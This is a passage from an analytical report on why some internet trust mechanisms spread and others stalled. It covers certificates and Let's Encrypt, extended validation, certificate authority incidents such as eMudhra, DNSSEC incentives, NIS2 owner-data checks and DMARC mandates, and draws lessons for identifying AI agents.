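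Let's Encrypt's importance depends on whether one counts websites or visits. In January 2019, it had issued more valid certificates than all other authorities combined, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of the full handshakes (the exchanges that set up secure connections) among people using the test version of Firefox. Most visits go to popular sites, which mostly used other authorities. Meanwhile, the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS had risen by more than 40 percentage points since 2015. Firefox handshakes and Chrome page loads are different measures, but the gap is so wide that Let's Encrypt's own certificates can hardly have produced most of the increase.

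Aas and colleagues, who helped create Let's Encrypt, credit it with significant growth in HTTPS. Their data support this for small websites, since most sites that adopted its certificates were new to HTTPS. The support is weaker for established websites, because 75% of the 94,000 Let's Encrypt sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019 had previously used another certificate authority.

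A company with millions of visitors could always afford $178, so the price of a certificate can't have held it back. Such companies may have been persuaded by browser features reserved for encrypted sites, the prospect of browser warnings, worries about government surveillance, or internet providers that inserted advertisements into pages. Nobody can separate the effects of these pressures using the dates, because every large site faced all of them within a few years, leaving no comparison group.

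Free certificates made it easier to justify warnings against sites without one, and the warnings gave site owners a reason to accept a free certificate. Either alone may not have had the same effect.

### The failure of extended validation

A domain-validated certificate confirms that the connection leads to hotel.example, but not which company owns that name. Extended validation was supposed to identify the company. Browsers displayed its legal name and country next to the web address, so that users could notice when these were missing from a fake site. Large companies paid for the extra checks. In 2019, more than 83% of the 100 most popular websites had a certificate with organisation or extended validation, while such certificates made up 18% of all trusted certificates.

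In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and their Google colleagues (2019) tested whether users paid any attention to the company name Chrome displayed. In January 2019 they hid the name from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of browsers in each group. If the name helped people decide whom to trust, those who no longer saw it should have been more hesitant to submit forms or enter card details.

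| Behaviour on sites with extended validation | Name displayed | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome suggested them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits on which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Users who saw the company name opened the panel more often, but were not substantially more likely to do anything in it. They may have been curious or clicked by accident because the name made the button larger. The researchers also ran 60 comparisons across the 20 most visited sites with extended validation. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only remaining difference was that users without the indicator visited one site about four times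 less on average.

The experiment resembles an attack in which a fake site copies everything from the real one except the company name. It did not test whether a missing name would help someone who was already suspicious for another reason, such as a strange web address. Some users may also have reacted in ways that Chrome did not measure, for example by entering a throwaway password.

Surveys gave similar results. The researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC, and varied the country beside the company name. People felt equally comfortable logging in when the indicator placed the company in Russia, Brazil or Mexico. At most 8% of the American participants and 5% of the British ones noticed anything odd about the country code in any version.

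Company names are not unique. One researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments firm and obtained an extended validation certificate for it. The certificate was accurate, but a user could easily have mistaken the new company for the payments firm. Names can also confuse users without any deception, as when the certificate for the budgeting site mint.com named its owner, Intuit.

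Chrome and Firefox removed the company name from the address bar in autumn 2019, after Safari had done so. On the four levels of success, extended validation achieved enrolment among large companies, and the certificate authorities did their checks. But it had almost no consequence, because users had to notice when the name was missing and then change their behaviour. With domain validation, the browser blocks the page or warns the user when the check fails. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend active warnings about suspicious sites over passive signs of approval.

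Despite this result, knowing the company behind an AI agent may still be useful, because a hotel's software can check a company name on every request without overlooking it. The hotel would also need a rule for which companies to accept and a way to distinguish two with the same name.

### What a certificate leaves unproved

The type of certificate that became common proves that its holder controls a domain name. A fraudster who registers a name resembling a hotel's controls that name, and can get a free certificate for it as easily as the hotel can get one for its own. The fraudster's site can then use HTTPS, which stops eavesdroppers from reading a victim's password but doesn't stop the fraudster from receiving it. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate trusted companies to steal passwords or money, already used HTTPS in 2019. Many had certificates from Let's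 Encrypt.

Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's list of unsafe websites, but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that certificate authorities can't monitor what a site does after receiving a certificate, and that withdrawing the certificate punishes a whole domain for what may be one bad page. They would leave the problem to browsers and search engines, which can check individual pages. This division of labour is reasonable only if users don't mistake the certificate for an endorsement. Chrome reduced that risk by dropping the word "Secure" from the address bar. The slides accompanying the study by Thompson and colleagues show the padlock alone from version 69 onward, with plans to remove that too.

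Without the company name, users have to rely on the web address, which many misread. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. They tried seven ways of displaying the address, most of them designed to emphasise the real domain. Overall, 85% identified the site as Google and only 13% gave the right answer. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that users were confident that they could read web addresses but were vulnerable to disguised ones.

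### Keeping certificate authorities honest

Any authority on the root list can normally issue a certificate for any website, so the hotel's security depends on the least careful authority as well as the one it chose. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on users in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root lists, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

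A fraudulent certificate is hard to discover if only its victims ever see it. Certificate Transparency addresses this by recording certificates in public logs. Anyone can add a certificate to a log, but nobody can delete one unnoticed. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority sends a preliminary version to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including the certificate, and the authority attaches the timestamp to the final version. Chrome has required these timestamps for extended validation certificates since 2015 and for all certificates issued after April 2018. It would reject new certificates from an authority that refused to use the logs.

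Logging lets the hotel, or a monitoring service, find a certificate in the hotel's name that the hotel never requested, but logging does not prevent fraud. Outsiders can also use the logs to look for authorities that break the rules.

Browsers later removed other authorities for less dramatic reasons. In 2017 Google concluded that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates on its behalf. Chrome withdrew trust in stages during 2018 because so many sites depended on Symantec. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust after repeated failures to follow the rules. In 2025 it announced the same for Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary.

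In the most recent case, a researcher reported on 17 October 2026 that anyone could work out the private keys for eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. The researcher proved it by signing a short message with each key. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness, which allowed anyone to impersonate any website. The company blamed an error in a script and said it had found no evidence of misuse, as reported in Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026).

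Browser makers reacted quickly. Jackson says in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla blocked the certificates in Firefox less than three hours after receiving the report. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft a day after that. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was withdrawing from the website certificate business.

Chrome still trusted another of eMudhra's root certificates. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program said that eMudhra had not satisfactorily answered questions about how it handled its keys. Chrome would therefore reject any certificate under that root whose earliest log timestamp was later than 16 November, while older ones would keep working until they expired. This gives customers time to switch. Using log timestamps also makes the deadline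 hard to evade, because an authority can put a false date on its own certificate but can't backdate an entry in a log that someone else runs.

The quick response did not reach all software. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, warned that many programs other than browsers do not receive lists of blocked certificates and needed an update. It listed the Linux distribution Ubuntu and the programming language Go as affected. An AI agent that fetches pages through such software could have kept accepting forged certificates until someone installed the update.

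Browser makers can also change the terms for authorities that have broken no rules, which gives them considerable power as gatekeepers. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Websites whose certificates depend on such a key have just over three months to replace those certificates before Chrome shows visitors a full-page warning.

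## Why did domain registration spread when signed records and accurate owner data did not?

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use, is the closest thing the internet has to a universal registry. Nobody can reach hotel.example until someone has registered that name, whereas a website can open without a certificate. Two additions to DNS have been much less successful. DNSSEC lets computers check that a domain's records are genuine, and a separate rule requires people who register a name to give their true contact details.

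### How a name gets registered

The hotel is the registrant, the name's holder. It buys the name from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy. The registrar passes the order to the registry operator, which keeps the master list of names under one ending. Each ending has only one operator. Verisign runs .com, for example, and SIDN runs the Dutch .nl. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, accredits registrars for generic endings such as .com, while country registries often set their own conditions. A DNS operator, often the registrar itself, runs the servers that answer lookups for hotel.example.

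A hotel that registers a domain name benefits from the first day, even if no other hotel has one, because every browser and email program already looks names up in the DNS. Unlike the users in Ozment and Schechter's model, who lose nothing by waiting, a hotel that waits may lose the name it wants, because each name can have only one holder.

Domain names are cheap enough that few businesses hesitate to register one. Registrars pay a basic price of €4.38 a year for a .nl name, according to SIDN's *Annual Report 2025*. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports 159.4 million .com names, or 42% of all domains. People also give names up when they no longer need them. The number of .nl names fell slightly in 2025, which SIDN attributes largely to more businesses closing and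 fewer starting up.

Even with domains, many more names are registered than are used for active websites. SIDN counts about 6.06 million .nl names but only a little over 1.5 million active .nl websites. Some of the other names may be used only for email, and investors hold others hoping to sell them.

### What DNSSEC does

The original DNS had no way of checking answers, so an attacker who forges one can send the hotel's customers to a different server. DNSSEC, which dates from 1997, adds signatures in four steps:

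1. The hotel's DNS operator generates a key pair, publishes the public key and signs the hotel's records.
2. The registrar sends the registry a fingerprint of that public key, known as a DS record.
3. The registry publishes the fingerprint and signs it with its own key, which the root of the DNS vouches for in the same way.
4. The user's resolver, a server that looks up names on the user's behalf, follows the signatures from the root down to the hotel's record. If one of them is wrong, it withholds the address.

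Internet providers run many of the resolvers, and the hotel doesn't control them. If a customer's resolver skips the fourth step, the hotel's signatures don't protect that customer. If the registrar skips the second step, even a resolver that checks signatures has nothing to check the hotel's key against.

The hotel gets little from signing. Because it has a certificate, browsers already warn customers who land on an impostor's server, although certificate authorities often rely on the DNS to check who controls a domain. Signing also adds a risk, because a mistake with the keys can make the hotel's domain unreachable for anyone whose resolver checks signatures. In SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, Frederic Cambus, who compiles DNSSEC statistics, blames low adoption partly on complexity and partly on the lack of direct benefit. A related protocol,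 DANE, might have provided such a benefit by letting owners publish their website's keys in signed records, but browser makers did not support it.

APNIC reports that in 2025 the validation rate, roughly the share of lookups that go through a resolver that checks signatures, was 36%, but only 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) gives a higher share, 18%, for the 1,000 most popular domains.

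Validation probably spread further because one company can switch it on for millions of people. When the Dutch provider KPN did so for its broadband and mobile customers, SIDN estimated that this covered 30–40% of the country's internet users. But few lookups are both signed and validated. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), a vendor's analysis of data from the network company Cloudflare, found that 9.9% of lookups were for signed domains and only 0.57% were validated from end to end, although one company's traffic can't represent the whole internet.

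### Default settings at registrars

For *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2017) bought domains from the 20 most popular registrars and from the ten registrars with the most signed domains, then tried to set up DNSSEC as an ordinary customer would. They combined the results with daily scans of every .com, .net and .org domain.

Only three of the 20 popular registrars would sign a domain they ran for a customer, and those three had different terms and different results. PCExtreme, a smaller Dutch company, is in the second group.

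| Registrar | How a customer got signed records | Share of domains fully signed, end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | By paying $35 a year | 0.02% |
| NameCheap | Automatically, but only on some plans | 0.59% |
| OVH | Free, on request | 25.9% |
| PCExtreme | Automatically | 97.0% |

Registrars attract different customers, so the table alone doesn't prove that the settings made the difference. PCExtreme's history is stronger evidence. When it enabled DNSSEC in March 2015, the signed share of its .com, .net and .org domains rose from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. Such a fast increase is unlikely to have come from customers changing their minds about security.

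Even customers who wanted DNSSEC often failed to complete the process. Cloudflare ran the DNS for many domains it had not sold, so those customers had to copy the fingerprint to their registrar themselves. About 39% of the Cloudflare domains with published keys had no fingerprint at the registry, which made their signatures useless. The manual process was also unsafe. One registrar's support agent accidentally installed the researchers' fingerprint on a stranger's domain, and another registrar accepted a new fingerprint from an email address unconnected to the account.

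Software can now do this work. The DNS operator publishes the new fingerprint in the domain's own records, and the registry collects and checks it. Registries in countries including Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic already allow this, but APNIC notes that .com and other generic endings cannot do so without ICANN's approval. *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* (Sheng and Thomassen, IETF, 2026) standardises details that had differed between registries. Free automated certificates helped small websites adopt HTTPS, but by then browsers were also pressuring websites to adopt it, and there is no comparable penalty for leaving a domain unsigned.

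### Paying registrars to sign

Some country registries subsidized signing. At the time of Chung and colleagues' study, registrars received €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl name. The Swedish registry had offered 10 kronor, or about $1.10. By the end of 2016, 51.6% of .nl domains and 46.7% of .se domains had published DNSSEC keys, compared with 0.7% of .com domains.

A hotel would not change its settings for a discount of €0.28 a year, but a registrar that runs 500,000 names would earn €140,000 a year for a change that it can largely automate. The Dutch registry deliberately aimed an earlier discount of €0.20 at a few large registrars that also ran their customers' DNS, according to slides published by eco, a German internet industry association. The number of signed names jumped from below 10,000 to almost 290,000 when the large registrars began signing, and later passed 900,000.

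Chung and colleagues looked for signs that money was the reason. The Swedish registrar Loopia completed the chain of signatures for its .se domains but not for .com. When the researchers bought a .com name from Loopia, the company signed the records but didn't send the fingerprint to the registry, although it did send one on request for a domain with outside servers. KPN did the same outside .nl. Both companies could complete the chain, but by default they did so only where they could earn a discount. The researchers call money a likely but unproven influence, because both companies sold .com names through a partner, and such arrangements delayed DNSSEC elsewhere.

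The Dutch and Swedish registries also had unusual expertise and promoted DNSSEC in other ways, so the discounts don't fully explain its adoption. A cleaner comparison comes from 2025, when SIDN, the Dutch registry, began paying registrars to support security.txt, a file that tells researchers where to report security flaws. The share of .nl websites with a valid file rose from 2.8% to 12.9% in a year, while adoption of the other standards SIDN promotes stayed roughly level.

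Norway's experience suggests that the payments can be temporary, because a registrar that has automated signing has little reason to switch it off. The country's registry, Norid, introduced DNSSEC in late 2014 with free training, a 10% discount and a contract that let registrars sign domains without asking each owner. Norid's *Last chance for discount on DNSSEC signing* reports that 54% of names were signed within a few months. The main discount ran for two years, with a final bonus in December 2017, and Norid's chief executive later told SIDN that the share had stayed at about that level.

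However, the gains were very uneven. Ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of Norway's signed domains in September 2018. In the Netherlands, just over 60% of names now have DNSSEC, but SIDN says further progress is slow and plans to review its incentives. The organisations with the most to protect were not always the first to adopt DNSSEC. CircleID's *Ten years of secure DNS at .SE and what we learned* (2015) reports that only 65 of 217 Swedish government agencies had signed domains after ten years of DNSSEC in the country.

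A discount can also reward careless work. SIDN Labs (2016), the Dutch registry's research arm, called the discount scheme very successful but warned that "money might outweigh quality". The registry therefore tested every signed name daily, and registrars with too many errors could lose future discounts.

### Why owner data was unreliable

Registrants also have to provide identity and contact details, which people can look up through the WHOIS protocol or its replacement, RDAP. RDAP provides the data in a more consistent format and can show different amounts to different users, but neither protocol can verify that a phone number is real.

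A domain works even if its owner gives a false phone number. Fraudsters have an obvious reason to lie, and until 2018 honest owners had one too, because anyone could look up their names and contact details. Registrars make their money by selling domains, so they have little reason to turn buyers away.

Registries and registrars often checked owner data only lightly. SIDN's *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* (2023) explains that SIDN checked .nl owners only after registration, and only if it had a reason to. Registrars for .com emailed the details to the buyer for confirmation, which shows that someone reads the mailbox but doesn't establish who that person is. Denmark was much stricter and required Danish registrants to prove their identity with the national electronic ID.

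According to *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* (Moynihan, 2024), when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, the domain industry was unsure how to apply it and removed personal data from the public WHOIS worldwide. Police and brand owners lost a tool they had used to trace fraud. The change protected honest registrants from strangers, but it also stopped outsiders from spotting and reporting false addresses.

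### What NIS2 changed

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, is meant to make the data accurate without making all of it public again. Article 28 requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete records, including the registrant's name, email address and phone number. They must have procedures for verifying the data and make those procedures public. They must also publish data that isn't personal, such as a company's details, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours.

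A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have been slow to pass them. Moynihan found that only four of the 27 met the October 2024 deadline. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court over the delay, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The directive also leaves open who must verify the data and how. SIDN warned that buyers, especially fraudsters, would move to registrars in countries where checks are cheap and easy.

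Germany's registry, DENIC, began screening registrations in April 2026, mainly for implausible, incomplete or inconsistent addresses. In Domain Brief's *Mit ersten Löschungen rechnen wir ab Anfang Oktober*, DENIC board member Thomas Keller said that about 36,000 of some 18 million .de names were in quarantine and no longer reachable. This 0.2% is not an estimate of how many records are false, because DENIC looks for suspicious entries and may miss a fraudster who copies a real address.

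Austria followed on 1 October 2026. If an owner doesn't verify questionable details within 21 days, the registry removes the name from the DNS, so the website and email stop working. The owner then has another 30 days to provide proof, according to Domain Brief's *NIS2 gilt jetzt auch für .at, nic.at meldet reibungslose Umstellung*. Both countries have made a working name, which registrants already care about, depend on accurate data.

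It is less clear whether this reduces fraud. INFERMAL, a 2024 study, found 70% fewer malicious registrations where registrars checked details when a customer opened an account or before the purchase. Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* adds that the study warns against basing rules on this result alone. Registrars that check early may differ in other ways, and some of the fraudsters they deter probably buy domains elsewhere. Checks can also cause an honest business to lose its website over an outdated address.

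### Which agents need to be found

Operators would voluntarily list their AI agents in a directory if nobody could reach an agent without it. A hotel with its own booking agent, for example, would have good reason to list it, because travellers' agents have to find it before they can deal with it. The hotel also wants to identify the travellers' agents, but they don't have the same reason to register. They make the first contact, as browsers do, and browsers have never needed domain names.

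Even the hotel's agent may not need a new directory, since other agents can already find it through hotel.example. The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory modelled on the DNS, would become essential only if agents had no other way of finding each other.

Few operators will go out of their way to join a registry that only adds assurance, for example by confirming who operates an agent. DNSSEC has the same problem. The Dutch and Norwegian schemes are a reason to start with the companies that host agents for many customers, because a small payment or a new default at one of them could enrol thousands of agents at once. Websites would still have to check the credentials. Removing agents with false details from a directory, as Germany and Austria now do with domain names, would put pressure on agents that need to be found there, such as the hotel's, but not on a visiting agent that never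 needed a listing.

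## What did it take to make email senders authenticate themselves?

Email senders, like visiting AI agents, make the first contact and need no directory listing to do so. SMTP, the protocol that carries email, dates from 1982 and has no built-in way to check a sender's address, so anyone can send mail in someone else's name. Engineers introduced a partial remedy in 2003. Two decades later, many senders still didn't use it, and the largest mailbox providers began to refuse mail from large senders that could not prove which domain they were writing from.

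### One forged message

Suppose a fraudster poses as bookings@hotel.example and emails a hotel guest to ask for card details. An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address when they pass the message along, while the guest sees only the address in the From line. The fraudster owns cheap-rooms.example, so he puts that domain in the envelope and hotel.example in the From line.

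The guest's mailbox provider can run three checks using records that domain owners publish in the DNS. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the sending server is on the domain's list of permitted servers. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) verifies a digital signature on each message. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the address the guest sees.

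| Check | What the provider compares | Result for the forged message |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The sending server with the list for the envelope domain | Pass, because the fraudster listed his own server |
| DKIM | The signature with the signing domain's public key | Pass, because the fraudster signed with his own key |
| DMARC | The domain in the From line with the domains that passed | Fail, because neither is hotel.example |

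A message passes DMARC if at least one of the first two checks succeeds for the domain in the From line. Without DMARC, forgeries could be easy to send. Hu and colleagues sent themselves a message that appeared to come from the US immigration service, and it reached their Yahoo inbox without any warning.

A failed or missing check is still ambiguous. As Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, point out, a message without a DKIM signature may come from a criminal or from an honest sender who doesn't use DKIM. The hotel can settle the question by publishing one of three DMARC policies for mail that fails:

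- "None" gives the provider no instruction, so it handles the message as it otherwise would.
- "Quarantine" asks it to put the message in the junk folder.
- "Reject" asks it to refuse the message before delivery.

If the hotel has chosen "reject", the provider can treat the message as forged and still accept unauthenticated mail from domains that have published no policy. Ozment and Schechter had proposed this kind of announcement in 2006, but DMARC doesn't require signed domain records, so its adoption didn't depend on DNSSEC. The policy is only a request, and providers can override it.

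The hotel can also ask providers to send it reports on mail that uses its name. These reveal forgeries and legitimate services that the hotel forgot to authorise, such as a newsletter company. If the hotel's record sets "reject" for its main domain but "none" for subdomains, the fraudster can still write from support.hotel.example.

### Slow voluntary adoption

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) combines earlier scans of the million most popular domains with its own. In 2014, 36.7% of these domains had an SPF record and 0.5% had a DMARC record. By May 2023, 60.2% had SPF and 22.6% had DMARC. Some domains don't use email, and among those set up to receive it, 79.3% had SPF. Adoption was much lower across the internet as a whole. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) scanned 251 million domains and found SPF records on 31% and DMARC records on 3%.

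The administrators whom Hu and colleagues interviewed described practical obstacles as well as weak incentives. Some didn't control their organisation's DNS records. In large universities, departments signed up for email marketing services without telling the central IT office, so nobody had a complete list of legitimate senders. A patent dispute over Sender ID, a related method from Microsoft, had also complicated the early years of email authentication.

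Many of those who did adopt SPF made mistakes. Czybik and colleagues found errors in 2.9% of SPF records, including simple ones such as "ipv4" where the standard requires "ip4". The hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needed 14 DNS lookups, though the limit is 10, which affected more than 68,000 domains. The researchers emailed 111,951 operators to explain what was wrong and how to fix it. Two weeks later, the number of errors had fallen by only 3.3%.

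### An order to US federal agencies

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal executive agencies to adopt DMARC, with exceptions for national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems. The order, published by CISA as *BOD 18-01*, gave agencies 90 days to publish at least a "none" policy and one year to reach "reject". Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and report regularly on their progress, which the department also checked by scanning their domains.

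Federal adoption of DMARC rose quickly. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* gives figures from Agari, an email security company. In one year, the share of federal domains with DMARC rose from about 18% to 85%, and the share at "reject" from under 10% to at least 74%. Agari's competitors reported less progress. Proofpoint found 62% at "reject", up from about 15% in January 2018. In Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018), the head of Valimail put compliance at just over 50%, up from 4%.

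All three companies sell email security, so they had an interest in publicising the subject. But the non-profit Internet Society also found low adoption among the top agencies in October 2017, when fewer than 40% had begun to adopt DMARC and 14% were enforcing it. Even the lowest later figure is a large increase for one year.

Organisations not covered by the order adopted DMARC much more slowly. In 2018, Agari found that 67% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had no DMARC policy, according to MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*. Czybik and colleagues report that 5.1% of the million most popular domains used DMARC that year. Neither group had a comparable deadline, though both also differ from government agencies in other ways.

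The federal figures look better than they should because many of the domains were easy to protect. In Agari's count, 52% of executive branch domains had reached "reject", but 66% of those were not set up to send email, so only about 18% of all the domains counted both sent mail and told providers to reject forgeries. An agency that sends nothing from a domain can't lose legitimate mail by rejecting everything. Protecting these domains is still worth doing, since a fraudster can forge an address at an unused government domain.

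Under the order, one authority could instruct every member, set a deadline and check the result from outside. Few agent identity schemes have that advantage. The order did not lead to wide adoption elsewhere, and four years after the deadline only 11.9% of the most popular domains had DMARC. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) found misconfigured email authentication at 766 of the 915 organisations that Chile's government had designated as vital, and called for an order modelled on the American one.

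### The bulk-sender rules

Google started in 2022 with a minimal requirement that all mail sent to Gmail addresses have some form of authentication. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%.

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies them to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. From February 2024 these senders had to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and make it easy to unsubscribe. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the offending messages, so that senders could find and fix the problem, and planned to start rejecting mail in April 2024. Google tightened enforcement again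 in November 2025.

Microsoft gave senders less time. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced Microsoft's requirements on 2 April 2025, and they took effect on 5 May. They cover domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and Microsoft's other consumer services. Microsoft rejects messages from these domains if they fail the requirements (*Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*).

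Companies can't email customers on Gmail or Outlook without going through those providers, so the rules were close to compulsory. They also removed the imbalance that administrators in Hu and colleagues' study had complained about, because a company that published no records now risked losing its own mail.

Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Outside measurements also show that adoption increased. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, counted 458,467 DMARC records among the million most popular domains in July 2026, or about 46%, twice the share in May 2023. He also found a visible jump in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* reports that adoption between February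 and December 2024 was more than twice as fast as in the same period of 2023.

The rules did not cause the whole increase. DMARC adoption among popular domains had already risen from 11.9% in 2022 to 22.6% in May 2023, before the announcement, although the two scans used different lists of sites. Microsoft's later rule seems to have added little. Länge and colleagues scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025 and found that DMARC adoption rose only from 55.6% to 58.4%. Most of the senders covered by Microsoft's rule had probably already complied with Google's.

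### Publishing a policy without enforcing it

All three companies accept a policy of "none", under which the forged hotel message can still reach the guest. A domain can therefore publish a DMARC record without using it to stop forgeries. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) has figures from well before the bulk-sender rules, and DMARCguard's *DMARC Adoption 2026* (2026) covers a broader set of domains than the lists of popular sites. In the table, a domain counts as enforcing DMARC if its policy is "quarantine" or "reject". The newer scans of popular sites also require that the policy apply to all failing messages, and Länge and colleagues check subdomains as well.

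| Domains scanned | Date | Share with a DMARC record | Share of those that enforce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million most popular | January 2017 | 3.1% | 24% | *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* |
| 100,000 most popular | April 2025 | 55.6% | 47% | Länge and colleagues |
| 5.5 million | February 2026 | 30.4% | 42% | DMARCguard |
| Million most popular | July 2026 | 46% | 47% | Berezin |

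In the latest scans, more than half of the domains with a DMARC record stop short of full enforcement, and most of those set their policy to "none". The most common record in Berezin's data, published by about 90,000 domains, contains only the version number and that policy. It doesn't request reports, so the owner learns nothing from it. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* quotes dmarcian, a company that helps organisations set up DMARC, which similarly found that the vast majority of domains that joined during the 2024 surge stayed at "none".

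Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules failed to move domains from publishing a policy to enforcing one. The share of publishing domains that enforce had fallen slightly in the month before his count. But each new domain that publishes a policy of "none" lowers that share, so it can fall even while more domains enforce. Among the million most popular domains, enforcement grew from 0.7% in January 2017 to about 21.5% in July 2026, though those two scans can't show how much of the growth came after the rules.

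"None" is a sensible place to start, because the hotel can read the reports, find the newsletter company it forgot and then move to "reject" without losing mail. According to DMARCguard, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says most organisations can move on from "none" after six to eight weeks. Few do so that quickly. In April 2025, Länge and colleagues found 19,625 domains that received reports but offered no protection. By December, only about 11% of them had moved to consistent enforcement with reports.

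One reason for staying at "none" is that genuine mail can fail the checks. Suppose the hotel's manager writes to a trade association's mailing list. The association's server, which isn't on the hotel's SPF list, sends the message on to the members. The list software also adds an unsubscribe footer, which invalidates the DKIM signature. If the hotel's policy is "reject", members' mailbox providers may refuse the message. Forwarding causes a similar problem with SPF, for example when students send their university mail on to Gmail, but a DKIM signature can survive if nothing changes the message.

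The administrators in Hu and colleagues' study also feared that they had overlooked a legitimate sender. One said that receivers sometimes find it easier to retrieve a message from the junk folder than to ask its sender to correct an SPF record. A lost confirmation does obvious and immediate harm to a company that depends on bookings, whereas a forgery may harm a stranger without the company ever finding out.

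In 2026 the IETF replaced the original DMARC specification with a more cautious version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. According to EmailLabs, an email delivery company, it discourages receivers from rejecting forwarded and mailing-list messages outright. Unless receivers have other evidence, they should treat such messages as "quarantine" even if the domain's policy is "reject".

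Agent identity schemes could run into the same problem. If a booking agency's software changes an AI travel agent's request while passing it on, the original signature may no longer match. Websites that reject every failed signature would turn away some honest customers.

### Spammers can authenticate too

Even a DMARC policy of "reject" protects only the domain that publishes it. A fraudster can still register a domain such as hotel-bookings.example, publish correct records for it and sign every message. Spammers adopted SPF early because they could list their own servers as easily as honest companies could. When such a message passes, the mailbox provider learns which domain is responsible for it, but not whether the domain's owners are honest.

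Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail, usually because they had authorised every server of a large provider. If other customers of that provider can send from the same servers, a forger among them may pass the domain's SPF check. In a case study, the researchers showed that these loose records make forgery easier.

Mailbox providers therefore also judge senders by their reputation. Google's bulk-sender rules require a spam rate below 0.3%, so a correctly authenticated sender can still lose access to inboxes if too many people report its messages. Authentication makes these judgements fairer, because without it complaints about forged messages could count against the hotel whose name the fraudster used. But reputation works poorly for a new domain, which has no history, and a spammer with a bad reputation can buy another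 domain for a few euros.

The amount of fraud the rules prevented is hard to measure. Google's figures count unauthenticated messages, which could have fallen because Google blocked criminals, because honest companies started signing their mail, or because spammers started signing theirs. Only the first is a direct reduction in abuse. AutoSPF also reports a 35% drop in phishing during the holiday season, but there was no comparison group, so the drop could reflect better filters or a shift to other methods. Email authentication has clearly reached the third level of success, because unauthenticated bulk mail now receives worse treatment, but the evidence that it has reached the fourth, less fraud, is much weaker.

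### The cost to small senders

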